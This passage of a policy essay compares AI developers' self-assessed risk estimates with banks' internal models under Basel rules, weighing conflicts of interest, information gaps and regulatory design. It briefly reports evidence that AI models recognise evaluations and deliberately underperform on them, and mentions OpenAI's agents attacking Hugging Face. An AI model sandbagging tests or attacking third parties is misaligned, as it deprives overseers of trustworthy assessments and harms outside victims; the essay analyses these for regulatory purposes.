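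Mehta cites evidence that AI models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. A dangerous model might then look safe to every assessor at once, and comparing assessors' results is least able to reveal an error they all share. Banks don't face this problem with borrowers, because running a test doesn't make a borrower less likely to default.

The small number of AI developers also makes comparison less reliable. The EBA could compare 43 banking groups on market risk, so an odd result stood out. Among five developers, the one with an unusual result might be the only one that is right. Mehta also notes that developers share test suites and hire one another's staff, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake. But five companies are far easier to inspect than the 65 banks in the ECB's review.

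Finally, a bank's shareholders bear the first losses when an estimated probability of default is too low, so they have some reason to care whether it is right. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on another company, and the victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the developer. The developer would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation, but perhaps too late to matter. This makes the developer's own figures harder to trust and is a further reason to have someone else check them.

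### Where it holds

AI developers have the same conflict of interest as banks. A favourable assessment lets a developer release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards, and the developer's own staff produce it. Amodei acknowledged this in the essay that proposed embedded evaluators, writing of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the conflict extends to writing the rules, since Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell its shares to the public. So far, this is evidence of a motive, but unlike the German loan data for banks, it doesn't show how much the motive changes the assessments.

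In both industries, regulators also know less than the firms they oversee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that current oversight happens mainly after the fact, depends on information from the regulated firm, and could become compliance in form only. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and hopes that embedded evaluators will make up for what it leaves out.

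The information gap between AI developers and their regulators differs somewhat from the one in banking, however. A bank knows more than outsiders about how often its small customers default. A developer knows more than outsiders about its training methods, its security and its agents' recent activity, but it has no such advantage in judging how hard it is to grow a pathogen or how a criminal gang would use a new tool. The Basel Committee left banks more freedom to model the customers they knew best. By the same logic, a regulator could rely on a developer for facts about its systems and look elsewhere for a judgement of how dangerous those systems are.

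### Should the developer's assessment decide anything?

The strongest argument against relying on AI developers' own risk estimates is that the Basel Committee abandoned banks' own models of operational risk, even though banks had years of loss records. AI developers have no catastrophic losses to put into a model. Even in ordinary company lending, where data were better, German banks reported lower probabilities of default when that saved them capital. It would be strange to give more weight to AI developers' estimates, which have less evidence behind them and come from companies whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

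The opposing argument is that nobody can yet assess AI risk better than the developers. Regulators who withdrew a bank's model could fall back on a standardised approach and decades of loss data from many banks, but they have little equivalent for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that existing risk assessment methods have limited use for frontier systems. A fixed rule based on compute would be wrong about many models, and a regulator without the developers' knowledge might not find out which ones.

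If every incident a developer found in its own records automatically led to a stricter requirement, developers would have a reason not to search. Anthropic found its four incidents through such a search.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can use an assessment without rewarding a favourable one. The developer would still have to assess its model, and a worrying result would add safeguards to a required minimum that no reassuring result could remove. American banks have worked under nearly the same arrangement since the Collins Amendment, which left them paying for credit models that bring little return. A developer in that position would want to spend and find as little as possible. The regulator would therefore have to make a thorough search a legal duty and send in people who can tell whether the developer has done one.
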